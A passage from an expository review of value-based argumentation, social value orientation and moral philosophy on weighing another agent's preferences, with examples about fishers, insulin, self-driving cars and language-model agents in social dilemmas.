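| Arguments that stand | Necessity, ownership, poverty | Necessity, compensation, poverty |

For an audience that ranks life first, the poverty argument defeats the compensation argument, which leaves the ownership argument standing. But the ownership argument can't defeat the necessity argument, so Hal may take the insulin and owes nothing. This audience accepts both that Hal infringed Carla's rights and that he was justified, even though the two arguments conflict. For an audience that ranks property first, the compensation argument survives and defeats the ownership argument, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it.

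Both audiences agree that Hal may take the insulin. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it survives under every ordering of the values, and subjectively acceptable if it survives only under some. If the arguments had no values attached, however, every attack would succeed. The poverty argument would defeat the compensation argument, leaving the ownership argument to defeat the necessity argument, and Hal would have to leave the insulin alone.

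This method makes it simple to adopt another agent's perspective. Suppose Hal ranks life first and Carla ranks property first. Hal keeps the arguments and the attacks, replaces his ordering of values with hers, and repeats the four steps. He learns that she will forgive the break-in but will expect payment even if he tells her he was desperate.

Alice may not need to know Bob's ordering. Suppose she argues that an announcement rule would promote benevolence by preventing fights. Bob objects that she would always get the best spot, which is bad for equality, and she suggests tossing a coin each day to decide who announces. These arguments have the same structure as necessity, ownership and compensation, so her case stands whichever of the two values Bob ranks higher. If he then objects that he would catch less, and she has no answer, she needs to know where he ranks achievement. Five values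 have 120 possible orderings, which a program can easily check one by one. Ten have over 3.6 million, but Bench-Capon expects most debates to involve only a few values.

The swap changes only the ordering. Bench-Capon assumes that the disputants agree on which arguments are relevant and which ones attack which others. If Bob doesn't see why a coin toss answers his complaint, Alice's prediction will be wrong even if she has his ordering right.

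### Arguing from the listener's values

Suppose a critic who wants Hal to pay tries to rebut the poverty argument by pointing out that courts punish starving people who steal food. This argument is based on property, so it will not sway an audience that ranks life first. It is also unnecessary for an audience that ranks property first, because that audience already wants Hal to pay.

To persuade an audience that ranks life first, the critic needs an argument about life, such as that Hal endangered Carla by using her insulin. This argument defeats the necessity argument. Hal's defender can reply that Carla is in no danger if Hal compensates her properly, but the framework labels compensation as an argument from property, so for this audience it fails against an argument from life. The necessity argument now stands only for people who rank property above life.

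This result, which Bench-Capon finds interesting, seems to be a product of the labelling. Whether payment would keep Carla safe is a factual question, and people who care most about life should care most about the answer. He ranks other factual claims above every value for every audience. If Hal checked that Carla had plenty of insulin, everyone must reject the claim that he endangered her, and the necessity argument stands again. If nobody knows how much she had, "she had plenty" and "she did not" attack each other, and listeners can believe whichever suits them. Hal can't count on persuading someone who ranks life first until he has settled the facts.

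### When breaking a norm is justified

Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, use the same method to decide whether an agent should obey a norm. Blocking or punishing forbidden actions can go wrong in unforeseen situations. For example, bollards that keep cars out of a park protect the people in it, but they also block an ambulance when someone there has a heart attack. To handle such cases, an agent has to decide what to do without relying on the norm, by considering which values each action would promote or harm.

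The main example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left. A driver finds a stationary obstacle in her lane while another car is approaching, and both cars could stop. If she carries on, she hits the obstacle. If she stops, she is safe but makes no progress, and progress is one of the values the rule serves. If she moves into the right-hand lane, she gets past if the other driver stops but collides with him head-on if he continues. If she mounts the pavement, she may hit pedestrians. A driver who ranks safety first should stop. But if no car is approaching, she can change lanes without harming any of these values, so breaking the rule is the best choice however she ranks them.

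A driver who breaks a norm for reasons that are good by her own ordering of values may still face a penalty. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out that the penalty can be waived only if whoever imposes it agrees that the violation was justified, and they name Gandhi and Mandela as people whose judges did not agree. A violator therefore has to evaluate the arguments under both her own ordering and the enforcer's. Suppose Alice has announced a fishing spot, and Bob takes it because it is sheltered and a storm is coming. If the harbourmaster ranks security above conformity, Bob can expect him to waive the fine. If Bob takes the spot for the bigger catch, he may feel equally justified, but a harbourmaster who ranks conformity above achievement will fine him.

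Some ways of ranking values are not acceptable grounds for breaking a norm. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite earlier work proposing that people should not rank their own lesser values above more important values of others. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant works all summer and then refuses to feed the starving grasshopper, who spent the summer singing. If the ant refuses for the sake of his own pleasure, he ranks it above the grasshopper's life and fails the proposed test. But he could also say that he is putting justice before mercy, which is easier to defend. The strictness of the test therefore depends on how the values are labeled, and a violator can choose labels that favor him.

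Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that agents learn acceptable value orderings from court decisions, which often depend on a choice between values, and from stories told to teach a moral. These sources may support more than one ordering. In the parable of the prodigal son, the father takes his son back, whereas the ant turns the grasshopper away. An agent that learned from both stories would still have to find out which ordering the harbourmaster prefers.

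### Working back from arguments to an ordering

Alice can also work backwards from the arguments Bob accepts and rejects, looking for value orderings that would explain his choices. *Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2007) gives an algorithm for this, based on two requirements. If Bob accepts both an argument and its attacker, he must rank the attacked argument's value higher. If he rejects an argument, another argument he accepts must successfully attack it.

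Suppose someone accepts necessity, ownership and poverty in Hal's case but rejects compensation. He must rank life above property, because ownership attacks necessity and he accepts both. His rejection of compensation fits this ordering, since poverty then defeats compensation. If he accepts necessity, compensation and poverty but rejects ownership, he must rank property above life, because poverty attacks compensation and he accepts both. If he accepts both ownership and compensation, no ordering of the two values is consistent with his choices, because one argument attacks the other and both promote property. In that case he has either made a mistake or doesn't see the conflict.

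A person who accepts only ownership and poverty is a harder case. He rejects necessity, so he can't rank life above property, and he rejects compensation, so he can't rank property above life. Having no preference between the two values would explain his views. The algorithm as printed gets this case wrong. It returns no constraints on the ordering, which is supposed to mean that every ranking would fit, because it checks whether the attacks needed for the rejections could succeed without recording the preferences they depend on. Alice should therefore check any answer by running the method forwards.

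People seldom give an opinion on every argument. Bench-Capon and colleagues also handle cases where someone insists on some arguments, refuses others and doesn't mind whether the rest are accepted. They model this as a dialogue in which an opponent looks for an argument that defeats the person's position, and a proponent answers by adding an optional argument or committing to a preference between two values. The proponent commits to as little as possible, so the final preferences are ones the position needed.

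They try this on a version of the insulin case with four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth. Both people have money, and the aim is a position they can share, in which Hal takes the insulin and compensates Carla. The opponent objects that taking the insulin costs Carla money, so the proponent has to rank Hal's life above her wealth. The opponent then objects that compensation costs Hal money, so the proponent ranks Carla's life above his wealth. If Hal wants the insulin but refuses to pay, the dialogue ends with both his life and his wealth ranked above Carla's wealth, which Carla could infer from his refusal.

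When Bench-Capon and colleagues apply the dialogue to Coleman and Christie, it is less clear what the orderings explain. In this version Hal has no money. Coleman thinks Hal should not take the insulin, and the dialogue finds that Coleman must rank Carla's life above Hal's wealth. Christie thinks Hal should take it, and must rank Hal's life above Carla's wealth. They conclude that Coleman favours Carla and Christie favours Hal. But anyone who ranks all lives above all wealth holds both preferences. The dialogue also lets the two sides assume different facts. Coleman's side supposes that Carla has no money to replace her insulin, and Christie's side supposes that she does. Alice could likewise mistake a disagreement with Bob about the facts for a difference in values.

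The other agent may also have no ordering until the argument starts. Bench-Capon and colleagues follow the philosopher John Searle in thinking that people usually form their preferences by reasoning about what to do, rather than starting with a finished ranking. If so, Alice's questions may help form the ordering she is trying to discover.

### Agents that choose their reasons

In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated agents that fit their reasons to the values of the people involved. Their framework, Exanna, uses numerical weights and learned rules instead of attacks between arguments, but it addresses which reasons a norm violator should give.

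The simulation had 200 agents in a pandemic. Half cared only about health and half only about freedom, which meant following their own preferences. The agents moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital. When they met someone, they decided whether to wear a mask and then gave a reason, such as that there was no risk of infection and the other person was a colleague. The listener added this information to its beliefs and worked out what it would have done. If it would have done the same, it accepted the reason and rewarded the speaker. Otherwise it penalized the speaker, and the penalty was four times as large from family as from strangers.

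Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies of agents over ten runs of 30,000 steps each. In the first, agents shared everything they knew about the situation. In the second, they shared the rules behind their decisions. In the third, Exanna agents also shared their rules but left out private facts unrelated to either side's values.

| | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
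| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information kept back | 0% | about 0% | 25% |
| Deviation from own goals (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Tzeng and colleagues report large effect sizes, calculated by dividing the difference between two societies' averages by the comparison society's standard deviation. For payoffs, Exanna's advantage was 1.80 over the society that shared everything and 3.11 over the society that shared rules. The same two numbers appear for the share of reasons accepted, which may be a slip. Acceptance rose by only about two percentage points. The effect sizes are large because results within each society hardly varied, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02 for acceptance. The privacy result follows largely from the design, since only Exanna agents were instructed to withhold private facts. Exanna's deviation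 from goals differed significantly only from that of the society that shared rules.

It isn't clear that better reasons produced the higher payoffs. Exanna agents received more penalties than the others at first, and then learned to deviate from their own goals. Only their society developed the norm of wearing a mask with colleagues at the office even when one would rather not. So the agents may have done better partly by giving way more often rather than by persuading anyone. They also knew one another's values from the start, whereas Alice would have to estimate other agents' values.

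Leaving out facts that don't matter to the listener protects privacy, as when someone with eczema explains that the office is safe without mentioning her skin. A speaker could also use such omissions to mislead. If Bob knows the harbourmaster cares about security, he can mention the storm and keep quiet about the catch.

### What an ordering leaves out

Alice needs much less information for value-based argumentation than for scoring expected outcomes. She doesn't have to quantify how strongly Bob feels about anything or how likely each outcome is. A few arguments that he accepts may reveal the part of his value ordering she needs. She can also explain why she expects him to agree, giving reasons he could dispute.

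In exchange, she accepts that, as in any strict ranking, a large gain on a lower value can't make up for a small loss on a higher one. Bench-Capon's framework also doesn't add arguments together, so ten people's property rights would count no more against Hal's life than Carla's alone.

In the fishers example, this can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose achievement matters one and a half times as much to Bob as each of his other values. On Montes's scores, the announcement rule then totals −0.31 for him, against −0.53 for the default and −0.64 for the race. He dislikes losing to Alice but prefers that to the fights. Value-based argumentation would use only the fact that achievement comes first. The argument that the rule puts him behind Alice would defeat every argument for it from benevolence or equality, and Alice would wrongly expect him to reject the rule.

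The lack of probabilities is also a limitation. Whether a driver should pull out to pass an obstacle depends on how likely the approaching car is to stop. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that the driver could either argue about what the other driver will do or calculate an expected value. But that calculation requires the numbers that the method was meant to avoid.

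## Measuring how much an agent cares about others' outcomes

Alice estimates that the announcement rule scores −0.87 for Bob on achievement, but how much she minds also depends on how much she cares about Bob's outcomes. In psychology, a person's social value orientation is the weight she gives to other people's outcomes relative to her own. Psychologists usually express it as an angle on a graph with her own gain on the horizontal axis and the other person's gain on the vertical axis. The angle is 0° for someone who cares only about her own gain, 45° for someone who cares equally about both, and 90° for someone who cares only about the other person's gain. A negative angle means she wants the other person to have less.

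### Six choices and an angle

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a short test called the slider measure. The respondent divides points between herself and another person six times. Each time, she marks the allocation she likes best on a slider that runs between two fixed pairs of payoffs. Suppose Alice makes these choices, with her own points listed first.

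| Slider | One end | Other end | Alice's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 72, 47 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 88, 63 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 93, 68 |
| Average | | | 87.2, 66.3 |

To get the angle, subtract 50 from each average, divide the other person's result by Alice's, and take the inverse tangent:

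Angle = arctan((66.3 − 50) ÷ (87.2 − 50)) = arctan(0.44) ≈ 23.7°

Murphy and colleagues worked out what a perfectly consistent person of each type would score, and put the boundaries halfway between neighbouring types.

| Type | Score if perfectly consistent | Band |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive (wants the biggest lead) | −16.26° | Below −12.04° |
| Individualistic (wants the most for herself) | −7.82° to 7.82° | −12.04° to 22.45° |
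| Prosocial (wants the largest total or an equal split) | 37.09° to 52.91° | 22.45° to 57.15° |
| Altruistic (wants the most for the other person) | 61.39° | Above 57.15° |

Alice's score is just over one degree above the cutoff for prosocial. If she had moved slider 4 slightly in her own favour, to 76 for herself and 36 for the other person, she would have scored 21.0° and counted as an individualist. Murphy and colleagues advise against sorting people into these categories because doing so discards most of the information in the score.

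A score near that boundary may also come from careless answers. Someone who left every slider in the middle would get 22.6°, which looks like mild concern for others. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* also reports that the test sorts random answers unevenly into the categories. Researchers therefore check whether a person's six answers are consistent before using the score.

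The angle also can't distinguish a person who wants the largest total from one who wants an equal split. Only the first would choose 10 fish for herself and 5 for Bob over 6 each. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional sliders to separate these motives. Among 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% were closer to wanting equality and 45% to wanting the largest total. Two fishers with the same angle could therefore disagree about a rule that raised the total catch but divided it unequally.

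### How stable the angle is, and what it predicts

When 46 students took the slider test twice, a week apart, their scores correlated at 0.915. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra, 2022) examined stability over a longer period by testing 495 Dutch adults every month for six months. The correlation between any two months was at least 0.66. Among the 230 people who took part every time, the intra-class correlation, which measures how consistent each person's scores are relative to the differences between people, was 0.78.

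These figures exclude about 14% of the responses, which were too inconsistent to use. The points in the Dutch study were also hypothetical. An earlier study of students, cited by de Matos Fernandes and colleagues, found a correlation over a week of 0.75 when people weren't paid for their choices but only 0.35 when they were. The paid group had just 62 people, but the result is a reason to be careful about applying hypothetical answers to real catches.

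A person's angle predicts their angle on a retest better than it predicts their behaviour. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the test and then play a prisoner's dilemma once, for money, with an anonymous partner. Angles and cooperation correlated at 0.239, so the angle accounted for about 6% of the variation in choices. The correlation is weak, but few traits predict such choices better. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) cites work by Thielmann and colleagues from 2020 in which orientation had the strongest correlation with decisions in social dilemmas, where self-interest conflicts with the interest of the group.

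One likely reason for the weak correlation is that a prosocial player may still defect if she expects her partner to. People may also care less about someone who has treated them badly. *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2013) studies how the weight people give to another person changes with that person's intentions or past behaviour. The slider test involves a stranger, so Alice's score may be a poor guide to how she would treat Bob, whom she knows.

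### The formula for artificial agents

Programmers can give an artificial agent an orientation directly. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, use this formula, in which θ is the agent's angle:

Utility = own reward × cos θ + others' average reward × sin θ

The tangent of θ is how much the agent values a point for the others relative to a point for itself. At 45° it is 1, so the agent values the two equally. At 22° it is 0.4.

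Alice can apply the formula to the three fishing rules, using only the achievement scores from Montes's table. These are her results at four angles.

| Alice's angle | Default | Race | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 20° | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 30° | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.09 |

Moving from the announcement rule to the race rule lowers Alice's score by 0.43 (from 1.0 to 0.57) and raises Bob's by 1.06 (from −0.87 to 0.19). The two rules tie when tan θ = 0.43 ÷ 1.06, at an angle of about 22°. Alice favours the announcement rule below that angle and the race rule above it. She never favours the default rule between 0° and 90°, because both fishers score lower under it than under the race rule.

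This calculation treats a point on Alice's scale as worth the same as a point on Bob's. It also depends on what counts as Bob's outcome. His achievement score measures his lead over Alice, so Alice gives weight to his wish to beat her when she counts it. In the payoffs reconstructed from Montes's scores, Bob catches an average of 7.3 units under the race rule and 5 under the announcement rule, while Alice catches 5.7 and 10. If Alice cared about his catch instead of his lead, she would favour the race only above about 62°. At 45°, she would choose the announcement rule, which gives them a combined 15 units instead of 13.

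Bob's rivalry could be an orientation. An agent at −45° wants to maximise its own gain minus the other's, which is what Bob wants if he measures achievement by his lead. Alice can therefore model his rivalry as his grounding of achievement or as his orientation, but including both would count it twice.

Alice can't put her slider score into the formula, because the two angles measure different things. An agent that follows the formula nearly always prefers one end of a slider to any point in between. On the six sliders, any such agent whose angle in the formula is between 0° and about 22° would score 7.8°, and any whose angle is between about 23° and 45° would score 37.1°. So a person who scores 7.8°, which Murphy and colleagues call perfectly individualistic, may still value another's gain at up to 40% of her own. Alice's three in-between choices suggest that she isn't maximising a weighted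 sum. She may, for instance, care about other people's gains only until the gap becomes small enough.

Because the formula averages the others' outcomes, an agent with a given angle puts less weight on each person's outcome in a larger group. Suppose Alice has an angle of 45° and shares a harbour with ten other fishers. She would support a rule that gives her one more fish and Bob nine fewer, because it lowers the others' average by 0.9. She would need an angle of about 84° to judge rules by the group's total catch.

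An earlier version of the formula, in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), compares the agent's target angle with the angle of the group's actual rewards and penalises the agent more the further apart they are. Catches of 3 and 3 match a target of 45°, while catches of 10 and 5 miss it by about 18°, so this version can favour an equal split even when both fishers get less. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) instead combines an orientation with a separate preference for fairness.

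### Whose outcomes count, and which values

Whose outcomes an agent cares about (its orientation) is separate from which values it prioritizes (its value ordering). In the calculation above, Alice considers only achievement, whatever her orientation angle. A coach who values achievement may want it mainly for her athletes, and a hermit who puts security first may want it only for himself.

The two overlap. Schwartz divides his values into those with a personal focus, such as achievement, power and stimulation, and those with a social focus, such as benevolence, universalism, conformity and tradition. Someone who ranks benevolence and universalism highly will probably have a higher angle than someone who ranks power highly. But Bob could rank conformity first because he thinks everyone should follow the rules, and still not care how much Alice catches. His angle could then be close to 0° even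 though his ordering is socially focused.

This difference affects how an agent treats norms. In the formula, a rule matters only through its effect on rewards, so a prosocial agent will break a rule if that helps others enough, and a selfish agent will keep it if the fine is high enough. To represent a fisher who keeps his word for its own sake, a programmer has to add a value such as conformity.

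Values can also affect relationships in ways that an orientation angle doesn't capture. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) gave pairs of language-model agents particular values instead of orientations, and found that similar values led to more trust. Sharing an orientation doesn't necessarily have that effect, because two agents at −45° each want the other to lose.

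### Estimating another agent's orientation

Alice could ask Bob to take the slider test, but he might answer generously if he knew why she was asking. She could also watch what he gives up. If he takes a spot where he catches 2 fewer fish and she catches 5 more, he must value each fish she gets at least 40% as much as one of his own, which means an angle of at least 22° in the formula.

Self-driving car researchers use this idea to anticipate other drivers. Schwarting and colleagues did influential work on it in 2019. According to *Human-like Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection using Social Value Orientation* (2023), they predicted what human drivers would do by estimating the drivers' orientations, and tested the method on merging and on left turns across traffic. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) credits them with showing that a game-theoretic model explains human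 driving better when it includes social preferences.

Later researchers built on the approach. The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) explains that a program can learn a driver's orientation from recorded trajectories by inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use to learn value weights. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) treats each driver's orientation as a hidden quantity that determines how the driver weighs their own reward against the average reward of nearby vehicles.

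*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* also objects that the method requires every benefit to belong either to the driver or to someone else, but avoiding a collision benefits both. For example, suppose a driver slows down for a merging car, which delays him by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 5. An observer thinks his angle is equally likely to be 0° or 45°, and uses the logistic choice rule with a sensitivity of 1. Seeing him slow down raises the probability of 45° to 88%. Now suppose that not slowing down would also have risked a crash, and that avoiding this risk is worth 3 seconds to each driver. A selfish driver would then usually slow down too, so seeing him slow down raises the probability of 45° only to 58%.

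Alice has the same problem with Bob. If he gives way when they might otherwise fight, he may just be protecting himself. She learns more about how much he cares about her outcomes when he gives way despite having nothing to fear.

### What orientations do to cooperation

A high enough angle can eliminate a social dilemma. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Applying the formula to these payoffs shows that, whatever its partner does, an agent below 14° does better by defecting and an agent above 34° does better by cooperating. Between those angles, an agent's best choice is the opposite of its partner's.

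McKee and colleagues trained agents on a game in which two players collect coins of two colours. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. By the formula, an agent should leave such coins alone if its angle is above 27°. Agents at 0° learned to take every coin, and their combined score stayed around zero, while agents at 45° learned to leave the other player's coins, and their combined score rose. In the first of three studies, 101 people played with both kinds. They rated the 45° agents as warmer and preferred them as partners. Among the selfish agents, they preferred one that moved randomly half the time to one that played efficiently, presumably because it did them less harm.

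Madhushani and colleagues gave different angles to agents in the same group, and the agents learned more varied behaviour in several kinds of dilemma. The researchers then trained a selfish agent to play against this mixed group. The selfish agent learned to adapt to its partner in games where the best move depends on what the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma, it settled on a single way of playing and did poorly with new partners.

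### Language models with orientations

Researchers can give a language model an orientation by describing it in the prompt. Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory*, had three agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet trade resources over ten rounds. The agents agreed on exchanges and then decided privately whether to deliver what they had promised. Prosocial agents mostly did, while selfish ones often delivered less. The prosocial agents ended with resources worth 343.0 on average, compared with 300.3 for the selfish ones. But individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 84.1 and 108.8, and the researchers ran each experiment only five times, so the difference could be due to chance.

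Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, studied a problem closer to Alice and Bob's. Eight agents harvested a shared stock that regrew after each of six cycles, unless they had nearly exhausted it. In some runs, one agent was the leader, who proposed a harvesting policy and was the only agent with an orientation. With a full stock and average regrowth, each agent could sustainably take 6.25 units per cycle. These are the averages for GPT-4o when the prompt encouraged honesty.

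| Leader | Cycles survived | Runs that lasted all six cycles | Leader's harvest per cycle | Group's total harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 5.2 | 80% | 3.0 | 182 |
| Prosocial | 5.8 | 90% | 4.9 | 221 |
| Individualistic | 3.2 | 40% | 9.1 | 165 |
| Competitive | 1.1 | 0% | 34.7 | 101 |
| None | 1.9 | 0% | – | 118 |

A model told to outdo the group predictably takes too much. It is more interesting that one agent's orientation made such a difference to a group whose other members had none. Groups with an altruistic leader harvested less than groups with a prosocial one, so more concern for others wasn't always better. When the agents could elect a leader from four candidates after reading their proposed policies, they mostly chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes.

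However, selfish leaders don't always do worse. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* gave language models different angles and had them play Port of Mars, a game in which players divide their effort between their own goals and the upkeep of a shared colony. In trades, selfish players asked for more than they offered far more often than prosocial players did. But according to Faulkner and colleagues' summary of the study, less altruistic players were generally better at leading the colony to survive, possibly because they were better at making others contribute.

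These studies show that models can act out an orientation, but they don't show that models do so as people would. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with human players of the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing either to pass or to stop and take 75% of a growing pot, leaving 25% for the other. A selfish player who expects her partner to be selfish too stops at once. According to the formula, a player who expects her partner to stop on the next turn should still pass on the first turn if her angle is above 11°, and on the fifth if it is above 35°.

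The researchers gave each model the slider answers of real participants and had it play as each of them. Models with higher angles generally passed more often, as people do. Weighted by how common each set of answers was, the models' choices also came closer to the human results, with the average error falling by 25% in a version of the game where both players got nothing if nobody stopped, and by 36% in a version where they got equal shares. But in the first version, only two of the eight models came closer to the human results than a player who chose at random.

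When Saponara and colleagues gave the models the slider test, the models' own scores were less meaningful because they changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. GPT-5.4's score went from selfish to prosocial when they asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. Alice should therefore not treat a software agent's slider score as a stable fact about it.

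She might still use a model to predict how people with various orientations would respond to a rule. There is less evidence that it could predict Bob's own response, because Saponara and colleagues compared the models with the participants as a group. They didn't test whether a model given one person's six answers could predict what that person did.

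## What moral theories say about giving weight to another's ordering

Social value orientation describes how much Alice cares about Bob's outcomes, not how much she ought to care or whether his dislike of a rule is any reason for her to think worse of it. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, argues that two people could agree on all the facts of science, make no error of logic and understand every concept involved, and still disagree morally. Bob's opinion of the announcement rule is one more fact, and some further principle has to make it a reason for Alice. Philosophers disagree about which principle, if any, does so.

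### Hare: from knowing a preference to sharing it

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Richard Hare argued that anyone who fully understands what others want and makes any moral judgement must give their preferences the same weight as her own. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, sets out the argument with the example of a teacher who would like to cycle to the office. Two students, John and Mary, are waiting there and want him to drive, which is quicker. His preference for cycling has a strength of 4, and their preferences against it have strengths of 3 and 2.

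1. Moral judgements are universal. If the teacher says he ought to cycle, he must say the same about a situation in which he is John, with John's desires, and about one in which he is Mary.
2. He realises that as John he would oppose the cycling with strength 3, and as Mary with strength 2.
3. Knowing this, he now acquires preferences of the same strength about those imagined situations.
4. All three preferences are now his own, so he weighs them as he would any conflicting desires. The total is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he ought to drive.

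The conclusion is preference utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. Both the argument and the view rest on the assumption that the strengths of different people's preferences can be compared on one scale.

Gibbard isolated the third step in 1988 and named it Conditional Reflection. Hare thought it was true by the meaning of the word "I", because calling an imagined person "I" already means siding with what that person wants. Rabinowicz doubts this, because he knows that if he were a sadist he would want to cause pain, but knowing that doesn't make him want his sadistic self to get what it wants. The fishers' case is milder. Alice knows that if she were Bob, she would want the other fisher to finish behind her. She may find this petty and hope that nobody would give her what she wanted if she became like that.

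The agents in Montes's thesis also seem to be counterexamples, because they keep no new preference when they switch back from another agent's viewpoint. Hare could reply that they don't fully know what the other agent wants, since he held that nobody can know the extent of another's suffering without being equally motivated to avoid suffering it in that person's place. But then his argument doesn't apply to someone who predicts Bob perfectly and doesn't care, because by Hare's standard she lacks the knowledge it assumes.

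Rabinowicz suggests the principle might still hold as a requirement on ideally self-confident people, with exceptions for preferences they now regard as corrupted. But with such exceptions, Alice's own values determine which of Bob's she has to adopt.

The fourth step has a different problem. The teacher's three preferences concern three different situations. If he cycles today, he frustrates neither of the preferences about being a student, because he isn't one, so he has nothing to weigh. Hare's solution was to extend one preference to every situation and check whether it outweighs the opposing preference in each. This works for two people, so it would work for Alice and Bob. With three people it can go wrong, because the teacher's 4 outweighs John's 3 in one situation and Mary's 2 in the other, and the method never adds the students' preferences together.

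Several philosophers have tried to repair the step. Ingmar Persson proposed that the teacher pretend not to know which of the three situations is real and treat them as equally likely. Rabinowicz objects that a conclusion based on a pretence is only a pretence. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg suggested looking for the single attitude that differs least from the three preferences. If they measure the difference by ordinary geometric distance, the answer is the average, −1/3, and the teacher drives. If they add up the differences, the answer is the median, which ignores how strong the extreme preferences are. For preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the average is 1 and the median is 0, and the median would still be 0 if the 6 were 600. Only the first measure leads to utilitarianism, and Rabinowicz admits that he can't explain why a utilitarian should prefer it.

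Daniel Elstein's repair is closer to Hare's view. The teacher turns each preference into a universal reason that counts for or against cycling without settling the matter. All three reasons then apply in every situation, and they add up to −1. This restores the conflict, but it still needs the third step, because if Alice never acquires Bob's preferences, she has nothing to universalise on his behalf.

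### Harsanyi: an observer with other people's tastes

The economist John Harsanyi asked what an impartial observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. She must compare being Alice under the announcement rule with being Bob, with his rivalry, under the race rule. Economists call her ranking of such pairs of person and rule extended preferences. If the ranking also covers gambles and meets the standard conditions of decision theory, it puts both fishers' outcomes on one scale.

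Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think Alice can sensibly have preferences about being Bob, even though she can't be him. They borrow an example from David Lewis, in which a madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. He may believe this while knowing that Heimson is not Hume, because his belief is about himself in a way that doesn't depend on his name. Preferences can work in the same way. People can also prefer what they know they won't get, as when someone with an incurable illness would rather be well.

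But different observers may have different extended preferences, and then it isn't clear whose should count. Harsanyi thought that everyone's would coincide if the lives were described fully enough. He argued that any difference between two people's preferences has causes, and that if the description of each life includes those causes, both people will rank the lives alike.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows where this goes wrong. Suppose a person cares more about comfort and less about excitement as she ages. One formula for her preferences multiplies the logarithm of comfort by *t*/100, where *t* is her age, and adds the logarithm of excitement multiplied by 1 − *t*/100. With 40 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, she scores 2.65 at age 25 and 3.00 at age 50. Dividing the whole formula by *t*/100 leaves her preferences at each age unchanged,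 but the score now falls from 10.60 to 5.99. Neither the rise nor the fall shows whether she likes getting older, because her age affects how she ranks combinations of comfort and excitement but isn't itself one of the things ranked.

Extended preferences can also differ between people. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because he values adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Even if the descriptions of the two lives include the causes of each person's values, those causes still influence which life each person prefers.

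Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow seem to rely on a second argument. If Alice took on all of Bob's characteristics, nothing of her own would be left, so his life would be exactly as good for her as it is for him. The same is true of any other observer, so everyone who prefers what is better should rank the lives identically. Broome accepts everything except this conclusion about ranking. People may weigh knowledge against wealth differently without being irrational or misinformed, and he doubts that there is always a fact about which life is better.

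Greaves and Lederman find a deeper difficulty with using one person's extended preferences to make the comparison. Suppose Alice cares so little about rivalry that, even with Bob's tastes, she would rather catch more fish and trail a rival than catch fewer and lead. Bob has the opposite preference about his own life. An observer who used Alice's extended preferences would overrule Bob on what is good for Bob, which defeats the purpose of basing the comparison on people's preferences.

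The comparisons can even be circular. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer rule W to rule Z for themselves, but everyone would rather be Olga under Z than Neil under W, and would rather be Neil under Z than Olga under W. An observer who respects all these preferences must judge that Olga is better off under W than under Z, that Olga under Z is better off than Neil under W, that Neil is better off under W than under Z, and that Neil under Z is better off than Olga under W.

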